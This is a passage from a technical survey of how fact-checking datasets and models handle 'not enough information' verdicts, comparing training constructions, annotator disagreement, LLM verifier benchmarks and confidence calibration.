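Random sentences gave the better test score and the worse fact-checker. In the full system the evidence comes from a search, and a search mostly returns passages that are at least related to the claim. The model trained on random sentences called many of these passages supporting or refuting, which lowered its recall for NEI. (The last column applies FEVER's rule about returning the right evidence sentences. Without it the figures are 50.4% and 52.1%.)

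SciFact pairs its NEI claims with real abstracts. Its annotators wrote claims from sentences in which one scientific article cites another, then checked each claim against the cited article's abstract. Wadden and colleagues report that 63% of these abstracts contained evidence. The rest became the NEI cases, which are hard because a scientist thought the article relevant enough to cite and the deciding result may be in the body of the article. Annotators marked no sentences in these abstracts, so for these cases Wadden and colleagues trained the last stage of their system on the sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the claim.

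Trained on only 809 claims, that model learned to default to NEI. Extra training on FEVER corrected 44 of its verdicts, 36 of which had been NEI. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends the task to an open collection of abstracts, labels as NEI every abstract not identified as evidence. This saves annotation work, but the label is wrong for any abstract whose evidence was missed.

HoVer's published labels merge *refuted* and NEI, so a researcher who wants NEI cases from it has to make them. Removing one of the several facts needed to verify a claim will usually leave too little evidence to settle it.

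### Recording the construction

Qiu and colleagues built a test protocol, NEI-CAP, around the suspicion that a verifier's NEI score depends on the construction. They extend the usual triple of claim, evidence and label to

x = (c, E, y, z, g)

where z is the construction that produced E, and g is a group number that keeps all versions of a claim on the same side of the split between training and test data. The verifier never receives z or g. Researchers use z to report a separate score for each construction.

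Their main experiment uses five versions of SciFact, one for each construction in the table above except the removed fact. Every version of the test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI cases. Only the evidence in the NEI cases differs, so a difference in NEI score between versions comes from that evidence.

To check whether the supposedly hard cases were really NEI, two people independently judged 250 near-miss and cited-document candidates, then settled their disagreements together. They judged without seeing the dataset's labels, any model's predictions or how the candidates were constructed. They accepted 223 (89.2%) as valid NEI. Of the other 27, the evidence supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13. A hard NEI set built by rule alone would therefore have about one wrong label in nine, which matters a good deal if training penalises wrong answers heavily.

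The annotators classed 195 of the 223 valid cases as hard, and most of the others were off topic. Splitting the data by claim left 54 of the 195 for testing. The two annotators agreed on whether a case was valid 94.8% of the time, but on what kind of gap it had (a related topic, a near-miss or partial evidence) only 54.9% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about which gaps are hardest.

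### Training on one construction, testing on another

Qiu and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small encoder language model, as their main verifier and trained it to output a probability for each of the three labels. They trained it on each version of SciFact and tested it on all five. The table gives the F1 for NEI, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Predictable position | Unrelated text | Near-miss | Cited |
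|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unrelated text | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The verifier trained on placeholders scores a perfect 1.000 on placeholders but 0.000 on near-misses and cited passages, where it never answers "not enough information" (NEI). Two other encoders, RoBERTa and SciBERT, produced the same scores, and the results were identical across five runs of each of the three models.

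The placeholder-trained verifier seems to have learned that short evidence means NEI. The published averages imply that NEI packets contain about 2 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the placeholder set, 22 in the predictable-position set, 182 for unrelated text, 212 for cited passages and 225 for near-misses. Packets that settle a claim average about 265. The verifier scores 0.947 on the 22-token packets and zero on everything longer. Qiu and colleagues present this as a failure to recognise related but insufficient evidence. That is true, but length is a likelier explanation than difficulty, because the verifier also scores 0.000 on unrelated text, which ought to be easy.

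Another of their tests, on 114 human-checked hard cases, fits this reading. The evidence in these cases averages 24 tokens and comes from the same abstract as the decisive sentence. With placeholder training, DeBERTa labelled 89.8% of them as NEI, RoBERTa about half and SciBERT none. DeBERTa's result alone would suggest that placeholder training works, but the encoders apparently learned somewhat different shortcuts.

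The same test pairs each claim with a second packet that settles it. SciBERT trained on predictable-position evidence answered NEI on every insufficient packet, but it gave the right definite verdict on only 0.6% of the sufficient ones. Its perfect NEI recall therefore doesn't show that it can tell sufficient evidence from insufficient evidence.

Training on hard cases carries over to easy ones much better than the reverse, but it produces a verifier that does worse on the other two labels. When tested on cited passages, the verifier trained on cited passages scores about twice as high on NEI as the one trained on unrelated text. Its macro-F1 (the average over all three labels) is nevertheless lower, at 0.386 compared with 0.415, because its F1 on *supported* and *refuted* averages only 0.29. Its scores on easy NEI are mediocre, probably because it also answers NEI on claims that the evidence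 settles, which lowers its precision.

### How confident the errors are

The correct verdict is NEI for all 54 human-checked hard cases, so Qiu and colleagues report how often DeBERTa gave each verdict and the average probability it assigned to NEI.

| Trained on | Answered NEI | Answered *supported* | Answered *refuted* | Average probability of NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 0.398 |
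| Cited | 67.9% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.416 |
| Unrelated text | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% | 0.212 |
| Placeholder | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% | 0.013 |
| Predictable position | 0% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 0.014 |

After placeholder training, the verifier gives NEI a probability of 0.013 on cases where NEI is right, and Qiu and colleagues call these errors high-confidence misclassification. The verifier's confidence is high that the evidence settles the claim, but much lower about which way. The average probability is 0.540 for *supported* and 0.448 for *refuted*, and since 87% of its verdicts were *supported*, its average confidence in those verdicts cannot have been above 0.62. A service that required a confidence of 0.75 before publishing would have withheld many of them and recorded the claims as doubtful cases between true and false, when the actual problem was missing evidence.

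Some individual errors have far higher confidence. In one HoVer example, the claim is that rugby player Brett Herron's team competes in the Pro14 and the European Rugby Champions Cup. With one required fact removed from the packet, a placeholder-trained verifier assigned a probability of 0.981 to *supported* and 0.000 to NEI, so no plausible threshold would have stopped that verdict.

### Mixed training, and a larger model

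Real training sets often mix several constructions, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on mixtures. When trained on only the three easy kinds, it recognised 17.8% of the 54 hard cases. It recognised 77.0% when trained on the two hard kinds and 91.5% when trained on all five. Even with all five, its NEI F1 was about 0.90 on each easy construction but 0.80 on each hard one.

Adding easy examples to hard ones surprisingly helped on hard cases. This may be because the larger mixture contained more examples, since the mixtures combine the separate training sets. A second experiment, which held the number of examples fixed, supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model from 2024 that is much larger than the encoders, without training it on the task. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 831 examples, 294 of them NEI, varying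 only the evidence in those 294. The rows for the trained models are averages over five runs.

| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near-miss and cited | Recall on the 54 hard cases | F1 for *refuted* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Two hard kinds | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| All five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

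The untrained model recognised 52 of the 54 hard cases. After fine-tuning on placeholders, recall fell to 0.011, or about 3 right answers in 270 over the five runs. Fewer than 300 badly built examples can therefore remove a model's fairly good ability to handle missing evidence, while its score on matching test data rises to a perfect 1.000.

The untrained Qwen scored higher in the recall column than every fine-tuned version, including the balanced one, but it overused NEI, which a test made up entirely of NEI cases does not penalize. Across the five SciFact test sets, it answered NEI on 45.3% of cases when the correct share was 34.5%, and *refuted* on 9.3% when the correct share was 22.6%. Together with its overall NEI F1 of 0.824, these shares imply that about 27% of its NEI verdicts were on claims that the evidence settled. After balanced training, the model's verdicts were 43.0% supported,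 22.7% refuted and 34.3% NEI, almost exactly the true proportions.

The paired test gives a fairer comparison. A model passes on a claim only if it gets both the sufficient and the insufficient packet right. Of the 114 claims, the untrained model passed on 53.5%, the model trained on placeholders on 12.6%, and the model with balanced training on 65.4%. Balanced training therefore made Qwen a better verifier, even though its recall on hard NEI fell from 0.963 to 0.856.

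### How far these results reach

Fifty-four cases are enough to distinguish a score of 0% from one of 69%, since a verifier that scores 0 out of 54 could have a true rate of up to 6.6%, but they are too few to rank methods a few points apart. The researchers picked the cases for being hard, so the sample does not show how often such cases occur in practice.

Nearly everything above also comes from SciFact. Qiu and colleagues ran smaller checks on FEVER and HoVer, where models trained on placeholders again scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on near-misses or incomplete chains. A HoVer verifier trained on incomplete chains scored 0.835 on them. But nobody checked by hand that these cases were really NEI, and the FEVER models were simple word-counting programs.

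Qwen is the only chat model they fine-tuned. They had planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but dropped it because listing the three labels in a different order changed its NEI F1 by as much as 0.222. It is not known whether the much stronger models of 2026 would lose the ability to recognise missing evidence as easily. The next section covers how well such models do this without fine-tuning.

The practical advice does not depend on those answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state how they built each NEI example, report the worst score across construction methods alongside the average, and count how often a model labels an unresolved claim as supported. They also say the examples should resemble what the search stage returns. These results will mostly be related but insufficient abstracts for a system that searches research abstracts, and incomplete chains of evidence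 for one that combines facts from several articles.

### Deleting part of good evidence

Another way to build hard NEI examples is to delete parts of the evidence, as Atanasova and colleagues did in 2022 to test sufficiency. Their program removes either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as an adjective, a date or a subordinate clause. The topic, the source and most of the wording stay the same, so a model can't rely on most of the shortcuts described above.

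*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* trained three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) on FEVER, on HoVer and on VitaminC, a dataset of claims based on edits to Wikipedia. It then took claims that all three had judged correctly, deleted part of the evidence and ran the models again. Three annotators decided whether the remaining evidence was still enough. The resulting test set, *SufficientFacts*, has 3,000 cases.

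| The three models after the deletion | Cases | Annotators found the evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All kept a definite verdict | 1,000 | 430 |
| Disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All changed to NEI | 1,000 | 972 |

When all three models judged the evidence insufficient, it nearly always was, but it was also insufficient in 43% of the cases where all three judged it sufficient. (This is not the rate at which models miss gaps, because Atanasova and colleagues chose equal numbers of cases for each row.) The models did worst on HoVer with a whole sentence removed, where annotators found the evidence insufficient in 156 of the 200 cases that all three models had judged sufficient. When smaller parts of the HoVer evidence were removed, the count was 55 of 200. Some of the difference arises because a whole sentence is more likely to contain something necessary, but the models also seem to have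 been poor at connecting evidence from one article to the next.

Models noticed missing dates most often (63%) and missing adverbs least often (21%). For example, one claim is that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001, when the full evidence gives 2011. Without the year, the evidence no longer contradicts the claim. Another claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. If "heavily" is removed from the evidence, it still shows that he revised the screenplay, and a reader could reasonably consider that sufficient. The low rate for adverbs may therefore be partly due to strict labels, not only to model errors.

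Atanasova and colleagues then used deletion to make training data. For each claim with good evidence, they produced three new packets:

- The evidence with something deleted, labelled NEI. They kept it only if the two models not being trained both answered NEI.
- The evidence plus an extra sentence from the same document that shares many words with the claim. The label stays as it was.
- The extra sentence alone, labelled NEI.

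The extra sentence appears once with enough evidence and once with too little, so word overlap no longer predicts the label. In one version of the training, the researchers added these packets to the dataset. In the other, called contrastive learning, they added a second term to the quantity that training minimises, which pulls the model's internal representation of the original packet towards that of the sufficient packet and pushes it away from those of the insufficient ones.

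| BERT's macro-F1 on SufficientFacts | FEVER | HoVer | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.5 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| With contrastive learning | 65.8 | 74.9 | 62.3 |
| With the packets added as examples | 67.2 | 75.0 | 72.9 |

Just adding the examples worked at least as well in nearly every comparison, including those with the other two encoders. Scores on the datasets' ordinary test sets rose by less than three points, so a developer checking only those scores would hardly have noticed the change. The training also reduced guessing from the claim alone. When the HoVer packets were empty, the ordinary BERT model treated 36% of the claims as settled, but after either kind of new training it did so for fewer than 1%.

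NEI-CAP raises the possibility that these gains came from models learning to spot deletions. Atanasova and colleagues also tested the models on evidence that belonged to a different claim but shared words with the one being checked, which partly addresses this doubt. On FEVER, the three encoders recognised 82% to 85% of these cases as NEI before the new training and 88% to 95% after it. On VitaminC the results were mixed, and ALBERT fell from 81% to 76% with the added examples. The test also resembles the third kind of training packet, so it is only a modest check on transfer.

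Some errors remained after training. One HoVer claim credits the Bragg–Gray cavity theory to Louis Harold Gray, William Lawrence Bragg and a man knighted in 1920. The only evidence left was about William Henry Bragg's knighthood, which does not show who developed the theory, but RoBERTa answered *supported* before and after both kinds of training.

### When people disagree about sufficiency

Each of these methods relies on people to judge whether a packet is enough, and they often disagree. The best evidence of this disagreement comes from a dataset now called AmbiFC. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) presented its first version, which contained nearly 11,000 claims made from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators read sections of Wikipedia articles and marked whether each section supported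 the claim, refuted it or did neither. Two people read every section, and three more read any section in which someone had found evidence.

The annotators were unanimous on 63,201 sections. They split between a definite verdict and "neither" on 31,144, and between *supported* and *refuted* on 6,248. Disagreement about whether the evidence settled the claim was therefore about five times as common as disagreement about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Chance-corrected agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is what guessing would give) was only 0.36, compared with 0.68 for FEVER, whose purpose-written claims are less vague than real questions.

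One claim in the dataset is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to the evidence, the two differ only in the sweet basil added to the sweet kind. Whether that refutes the claim depends on how strictly the person asking meant "the same." Other claims leave out a place or a date. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States. About 15% of the claims had both a supporting and a refuting section, often for similar reasons.

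Annotators can often tell when a claim is hard to judge. *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of whether AI-written text stays faithful to its source documents, asked annotators to say when they were unsure, and chance-corrected agreement fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator was unsure. It cites a similar pattern in the later version of AmbiFC, where agreement was 0.55 when annotators were certain and 0.21 when they were not.

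The first version of AmbiFC handled disagreement among annotators by using a program to infer a single label for each section and dropping the 5% of annotations that were most uncertain. This makes the training set tidier but hides the cases where a confident verdict is least justified. Suppose three of five annotators choose NEI and two choose *supported*. A verifier's probability of 0.6 for NEI matches this split, but training on the single label NEI would push it towards 1. If a dataset keeps the individual votes, researchers can at least exclude such cases when they penalise wrong answers, or compare the verifier's probability with the share of annotators who chose NEI.

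## How well current models recognise missing evidence

A verifier can err by returning a definite verdict when the evidence does not settle the claim, or by returning "not enough information" (NEI) when it does. Accuracy counts both errors the same way, so two models with the same accuracy can have opposite faults. A developer who tries to fix one fault may also make the other worse.

Testing whether a model recognises missing evidence requires some evidence packets that should settle a claim and some that should not, ideally for the same claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of packet for 300 claims from AVeriTeC.

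### The same claims with and without their evidence

The sample has 105 supported claims, 105 refuted, 45 labelled "not enough information" (NEI) and 45 with conflicting evidence. Each claim has two packets, usually of eight passages each. The full packet contains the question-and-answer items that AVeriTeC's annotators wrote for the claim, topped up with items they wrote for other claims on similar topics. The stripped packet contains only items from other claims. Four open-weights models (models anyone can download and run) read the full packets and were told to use only the passages. Even the full packets should not settle the 45 NEI claims.

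| Model | Right, of 300 | Supported, of 105 | Refuted, of 105 | NEI, of 45 | Conflicting, of 45 | NEI answers given | Other verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 93 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 151 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 139 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 218 | 72% |

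The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), did best. The 27B model of the same family scored 10 points lower (95% interval 5 to 15 points). It scored lower because it answered "not enough information" (NEI) on half of the claims, and only 38 of those 151 answers were right. Its other verdicts were right slightly more often than the 9B model's.

Ranking the models by NEI recall would nearly reverse their order. Nemotron had the highest recall in the table, finding 42 of the 45 NEI claims, because it answered NEI on almost three quarters of all claims.

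Some of the 27B model's 113 wrong NEI answers would count as correct in a three-label dataset that merges conflicting evidence into NEI. Fifty-nine were on supported claims and at most 32 on refuted ones, so at least 22 were on claims with conflicting evidence. The 9B model would gain from the merge too, so the gap between the two models might not shrink.

On the stripped packets, the 9B model still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, about twice as many as the 27B model's 21. However, the 27B model withheld many more verdicts that the evidence supported. If NEI is the right answer to every stripped packet, the 9B model is right on 443 of all 600 packets (73.8%) and the 27B model on 435 (72.5%). The 27B model becomes the more accurate one when stripped packets make up more than about 58% of the total.

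Penalties of μ for a wrong NEI and λ for any other wrong verdict also change the ranking. The totals on the full packets are

- 9B: 186 − 50λ − 60μ
- 27B: 156 − 28λ − 113μ

With μ = 0, the 27B model wins for any λ above about 1.4. With equal penalties the 9B model always wins.

Both models tested by Pavlíček and colleagues gave far more verdicts on full evidence packets than on stripped ones, so the paper's conclusion that they did not separate the two situations is too strong. Its other conclusion, that the models differed only in how often they decided, holds up well. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a decision separates two kinds of case, regardless of any general tendency to answer "yes". For giving a verdict on full rather than stripped packets, d′ is 1.52 for the 9B model and 1.44 for the 27B model. The two models therefore seem about equally good at detecting whether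 evidence is present, and differ mostly in how much they need before giving a verdict. A prompt or a training penalty can plausibly move that threshold.

### Two men and some bacon

One claim in the sample is that two named men threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in jail. The only relevant item in the packet describes "the pair" throwing rashers of bacon and each getting eight months in prison, but does not name them. The reference label is *supported*. The 9B model gave that answer and called the missing names "a minor gap". The 27B model answered NEI because nothing linked these names to the event, and Gemma also answered NEI.

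The 27B model strictly followed the prompt, which allowed the models to answer *supported* only when the passages establish the whole claim. The annotators evidently used a looser standard. They presumably thought it unlikely that two separate pairs of men had thrown bacon at mosques and received the same sentence. A reader of a fact-check would probably agree with the annotators here, but the strict reading would be right if a newspaper had attached the wrong names to a real crime.

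These results are weaker evidence about the effect of model size than they appear in the table, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt using only the 9B model and did not try other wordings on the larger ones. They ran all four models with step-by-step reasoning switched off and with parameters stored at four-bit precision to save memory. They ran each test once, on a sample that deliberately has a higher share of NEI and conflicting claims than the dataset. The packets contained annotators' answers rather than web pages, so they were easier to read than the evidence in a working system would be.

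### Asking again, and demanding a quotation

When the 9B model judged each claim five times, with the passages in different orders, the majority verdict was right on 196 claims, 10 more than a single reading. Switching from a single reading to the majority vote changed whether the verdict was correct on 8% of the claims, so differences of a few claims between models mean little.

The other remedy in the study is a procedure called a Tribunal. Two copies of a model propose quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the packet. Another copy, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows without being shown which side proposed it. The program then derives the verdict from the remaining quotations. If none remain, the Tribunal abstains, which the study scores as NEI.

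With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal was right on 164 claims. It abstained on 132, including 63 that the plain 9B model had judged correctly. One of the program's rules caused some of these abstentions. For the claim that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP, the packet had three figures between 8% and 11%, and in one hearing both proposers and the auditor agreed that these refuted the claim. The program rejected the finding because the claim didn't state a year. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it gave one and the plain model's verdict elsewhere raised the number of correct verdicts to 195, about the same as the vote.

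Requiring a quotation did little to stop verdicts without evidence. On the stripped packets, the 9B Tribunal gave 38 such verdicts and the plain model gave 43, a difference within the noise. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the stripped packet included an item about an unrelated story from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted the item accurately but wrongly treated it as refuting the claim, and the auditor agreed with them.

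With the 27B model as auditor, the Tribunal gave 25 verdicts on stripped packets. On full packets, the 27B auditor also accepted fewer good findings than the 9B auditor, with 68 supporting findings compared with 106 from the same proposers. The 27B model was strict as an auditor, as it had been as a single judge.

### NEI answers that a program wrote

Every NEI in the table above came from the model, but in the companion study with the Labor Day claim, a program wrote 18 of the 33 NEI verdicts given despite complete evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues recorded what the program's rules did over all 293 claims they checked, taken from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up set of claims written to fool verifiers. The rules changed 24 verdicts to NEI. Ten of those changes replaced a correct verdict, five replaced a wrong verdict with a correct NEI, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with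 another. The rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%.

A rule about quoted speech caused most of the damage. When a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the passages showed who had said what and when. This check blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. It ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program misclassified "states" as a verb.

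In the other 15 cases the model itself chose NEI. Here are the reasons, as sorted by the AI model Claude and not independently validated:

| Why the model answered NEI | Cases |
|---|---|
| It wanted a direct denial, for example that benzodiazepine is a music genre, when the passage calls it a class of drugs | 5 |
| It found an odd phrase ambiguous, such as "started living" for being born | 2 |
| The evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model wanted evidence about the event | 4 |
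| The verdict needed a calculation or judgement, such as dividing two counts to check a percentage | 4 |

Only the last group looks like a plain failure to use the evidence. The others mostly reflect disagreement about how much a verifier may infer, as in the bacon example.

In an earlier experiment, before the speech rule was in use, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical packets for the same 293 claims. Every model ended with some NEI verdicts that looked needless, on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims with a definite label. The models themselves gave 391 of these 476 verdicts, and the program produced the other 85 by overruling them. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models ended with NEI. Nobody checked that these packets were sufficient, so some of the shared NEI verdicts may have been correct readings of a poor packet.

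### What happens when the search finds related pages

The opposite error appeared when the 9B model was given more text. In the first part of the companion study, the system searched small stores holding only the annotators' evidence. For 39 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled NEI, the store had nothing on the claim's subject. These are easy NEI cases, and the system got 38 right. For the other 26, which are mostly hard cases, the store had sentences from a closely related claim, and the system got 11 right.

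The researchers then replaced the small stores with all of Wikipedia, about 20.8 million passages. Now nearly every claim had related pages.

| Claims | Right with the small store | Right with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, NEI | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
| FEVER 2.0, NEI | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

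Overall accuracy on FEVER fell by 19 points, almost entirely because of errors on claims that lack evidence. The system did as well as before on claims that have evidence, so the drop was not a search problem. It gave definite verdicts on 48 of the 65 "not enough information" (NEI) claims, and three more runs failed to finish. On a further set of claims not used during development, the system was right on 67 of 238 NEI claims, or 28%.

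Some of those definite verdicts may be justified, because FEVER's annotators could have missed a page that settles a claim, and a search through all of Wikipedia might find it. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check the verdicts by hand, so 48 is an upper limit on errors of this kind. But labelling mistakes would have to be very common to explain the fall from 49 correct NEI verdicts to 14, and the 11 out of 26 in the small stores had already suggested the same problem.

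These two November 2026 studies seem to disagree about the 9B model, which answered NEI fairly often in one and very rarely in the other. Much of the difference comes from the evidence packets. The stripped packets contain items borrowed from other claims, which are on a similar topic but usually concern different people and events, while a Wikipedia search returns passages about the person or film in the claim. The stripped packets are therefore a fairly easy test, and 43 verdicts out of 300 probably understates how often this model would give a verdict on near-miss evidence.

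### Political claims whose fact-check did not turn up

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 commercial and open models on 6,137 claims from the American site PolitiFact, which rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with the site's verdict. For each claim, a search returned the three, six or nine closest summaries. The models could also answer "not enough information", and the prompt told them to do so if the summaries were not relevant.

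PolitiFact has no "not enough information" (NEI) label, so DeVerna and colleagues had no reference answers for it. They counted the evidence as sufficient if the retrieved summaries included the one for that exact claim, and as insufficient otherwise. The evidence was sufficient for 97% of claims. For the remaining 3%, where NEI counted as the right answer, the models often gave a truth label. Both recall and precision for NEI were low across models and settings.

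The low precision is less informative than the low recall. Models typically used NEI on fewer than 10% of claims, and a model that uses it on 10% when only 3% lack their summary cannot have a precision above 30%, even if it catches all of that 3%. The definition of sufficiency also weakens the recall result, because PolitiFact often checks near-identical claims, so a claim that lacks its own summary could be settled by the summary of another.

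The models used NEI almost twice as often on "Pants on Fire" claims, for which the search was also more likely to miss the right summary. This may be a sign that they were responding to the missing evidence, but they may instead have been responding to how outlandish the claims were.

The same tables also contain evidence of unnecessary NEI verdicts. When given six summaries, DeepSeek-V3 had an average precision of 0.97 over the six truth labels but a recall of 0.84. A wrong truth label lowers both figures, while an NEI lowers only recall, so NEI verdicts probably account for most of the lost recall. The packet contained PolitiFact's own verdict in nearly all of those cases. A model can therefore answer NEI when the evidence includes the verdict, yet assign a truth label to other claims when the relevant article is missing.

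### Near-zero scores in the AVeriTeC contests

Public contests test whole systems, which must find the evidence as well as judge it. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest on AVeriTeC. A claim counted as solved only if the verdict was right and the retrieved evidence was good enough. The best of 21 entries solved 63% of claims.

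*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) restricted entrants to open-weights models on one graphics card, with a minute per claim. The best of seven entries scored 33%. Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system scored above 0.1 on the "not enough information" and conflicting classes. The latest edition, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), used claims that combine text and images, and reports scores close to zero on both classes for every system.

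The contest gives no credit for a correct verdict without suitable evidence, so a score near zero does not show that the systems never recognised a gap. There may be little evidence to find for an NEI claim, and a system that correctly answers NEI can still fail the evidence requirement. The fixed-packet results suggest that this requirement has a large effect on the scores. When the four models were given the annotators' evidence and scored only on the verdict, they recognised between 33 and 42 of the 45 NEI claims. They recognised at most seven of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and Nemotron recognised none, so the near-zero contest scores on that class probably do reflect a failure of judgement.

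The contests also give teams little reason to work on either class. The two make up about 16% of AVeriTeC's training claims, so on a test set with the same mix, a system that never predicted either could still label about 84% of claims correctly.

### Does a larger model help?

The 9B model's lead over its larger relatives is the reverse of an earlier finding. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied question answering, where a model reads retrieved passages and then answers or says that it cannot. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label each set of passages as sufficient or insufficient, after finding that it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Strong commercial models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well with sufficient passages, but with insufficient passages they often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Smaller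 models often gave wrong answers or abstained even with sufficient passages.

Adding passages made the strong models abstain less often. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. A fall is desirable if the passages contain the answers, but in one of the three datasets the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

| Study | When evidence is missing | When evidence is there |
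|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues, question answering | Large models often answer wrongly | Large models mostly answer well; small ones err or abstain more |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, 300 fixed packets | Definite verdicts on 43 claims (9B) and 21 (27B) | Right on 146 (9B) and 117 (27B) of 210 supported and refuted claims |
| Pavlíček and colleagues, ten models | Not tested separately | NEI on 17 (9B), 37 (27B) and 28 (122B) of 215 claims, sufficiency unchecked |

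The two studies conflict partly because "large" means different things in them. The smallest model in the main comparison by Joren and colleagues was Gemma 27B, which is the same size as the model that counts as large in the fixed-packet study. The model sizes in the two studies hardly overlap, so both findings could hold if caution rises with size up to some point and then falls. The third row shows no steady trend even within one model family, because the 122B model answered NEI less often than the 27B model.

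The instructions are a more likely cause. Joren and colleagues used a basic prompt that had models answer questions step by step and allowed them to rely on memory. The verification prompt forbids memory, requires evidence for the whole claim and offers NEI as an ordinary label. If larger models follow instructions more closely, they will answer more often under the first prompt and hold back more often under the second. That fits the bacon case, though nobody has tested it directly. A small experiment could do so by running several sizes of one model family under a strict and a lenient prompt, on both sufficient and insufficient packets. Until then, model size is a poor guide to either error.

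None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The newest results come from open models that fit on a single machine, and the results for commercial models date from 2024 and early 2025. Stronger models should make fewer of both errors because they read evidence better, but the prompt or the training still has to define what counts as enough evidence.

### Being right without the evidence

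Models in the question-answering study were right on 35% to 62% of the questions whose passages were insufficient. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the model completed a partial answer from the passages using its own knowledge. For example, one question was about the role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The passages listed the film's actresses, but the model had to remember their sitcom roles. Joren and colleagues treat such answers as successes, and they advise against always abstaining when passages are insufficient because that would discard the correct answers.

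In claim verification, the same behaviour is an error because the verdict is supposed to rest on the packet, but accuracy scores can reward it. Of the 43 definite verdicts that the 9B model gave on stripped packets, 27 matched the reference label, as did 17 of the 27B model's 21. Random verdicts would have matched about 15 and 7, because supported and refuted claims each make up 35% of the sample. The models therefore had some source of information, either memory or a borrowed passage that happened to bear on the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues accept both explanations, so they do not treat the 43 and 21 as a clean error rate. Using a packet of invented facts, like the one about Acme's founder, would rule out memory.

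Memory is a weak substitute for evidence. Without summaries or web search, GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's label on only 27% of the political claims, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on 42%, even though PolitiFact had published its articles on the open web and most of the claims were old enough to have appeared in the models' training data. A model cannot have learned the answer to a claim made last week, so a verifier that relied on memory to score well on old claims will not have that advantage on new ones.

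## Why confidence in unresolved cases is hard to calibrate

A verifier that misuses NEI would do less harm if its confidence were lower on the NEI verdicts it gets wrong, because a program could then withhold those verdicts or send them to a person. The little evidence available suggests that confidence predicts correctness less well for NEI verdicts than for definite ones.

### Label probabilities in Veri-R1

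He, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the link between confidence and accuracy most directly in *Veri-R1*, using small Qwen and Llama models that search for evidence and then give a verdict. They compared the accuracy of verdicts where the model's confidence in its chosen label was below 0.85 with those where it was above 0.95. *Supported* and *refuted* verdicts were right more often in the higher band. "Not enough information" (NEI) verdicts had lower confidence overall, and higher confidence did not reliably mean that they were more likely to be right. In some cases, the more confident NEI verdicts were right less often.

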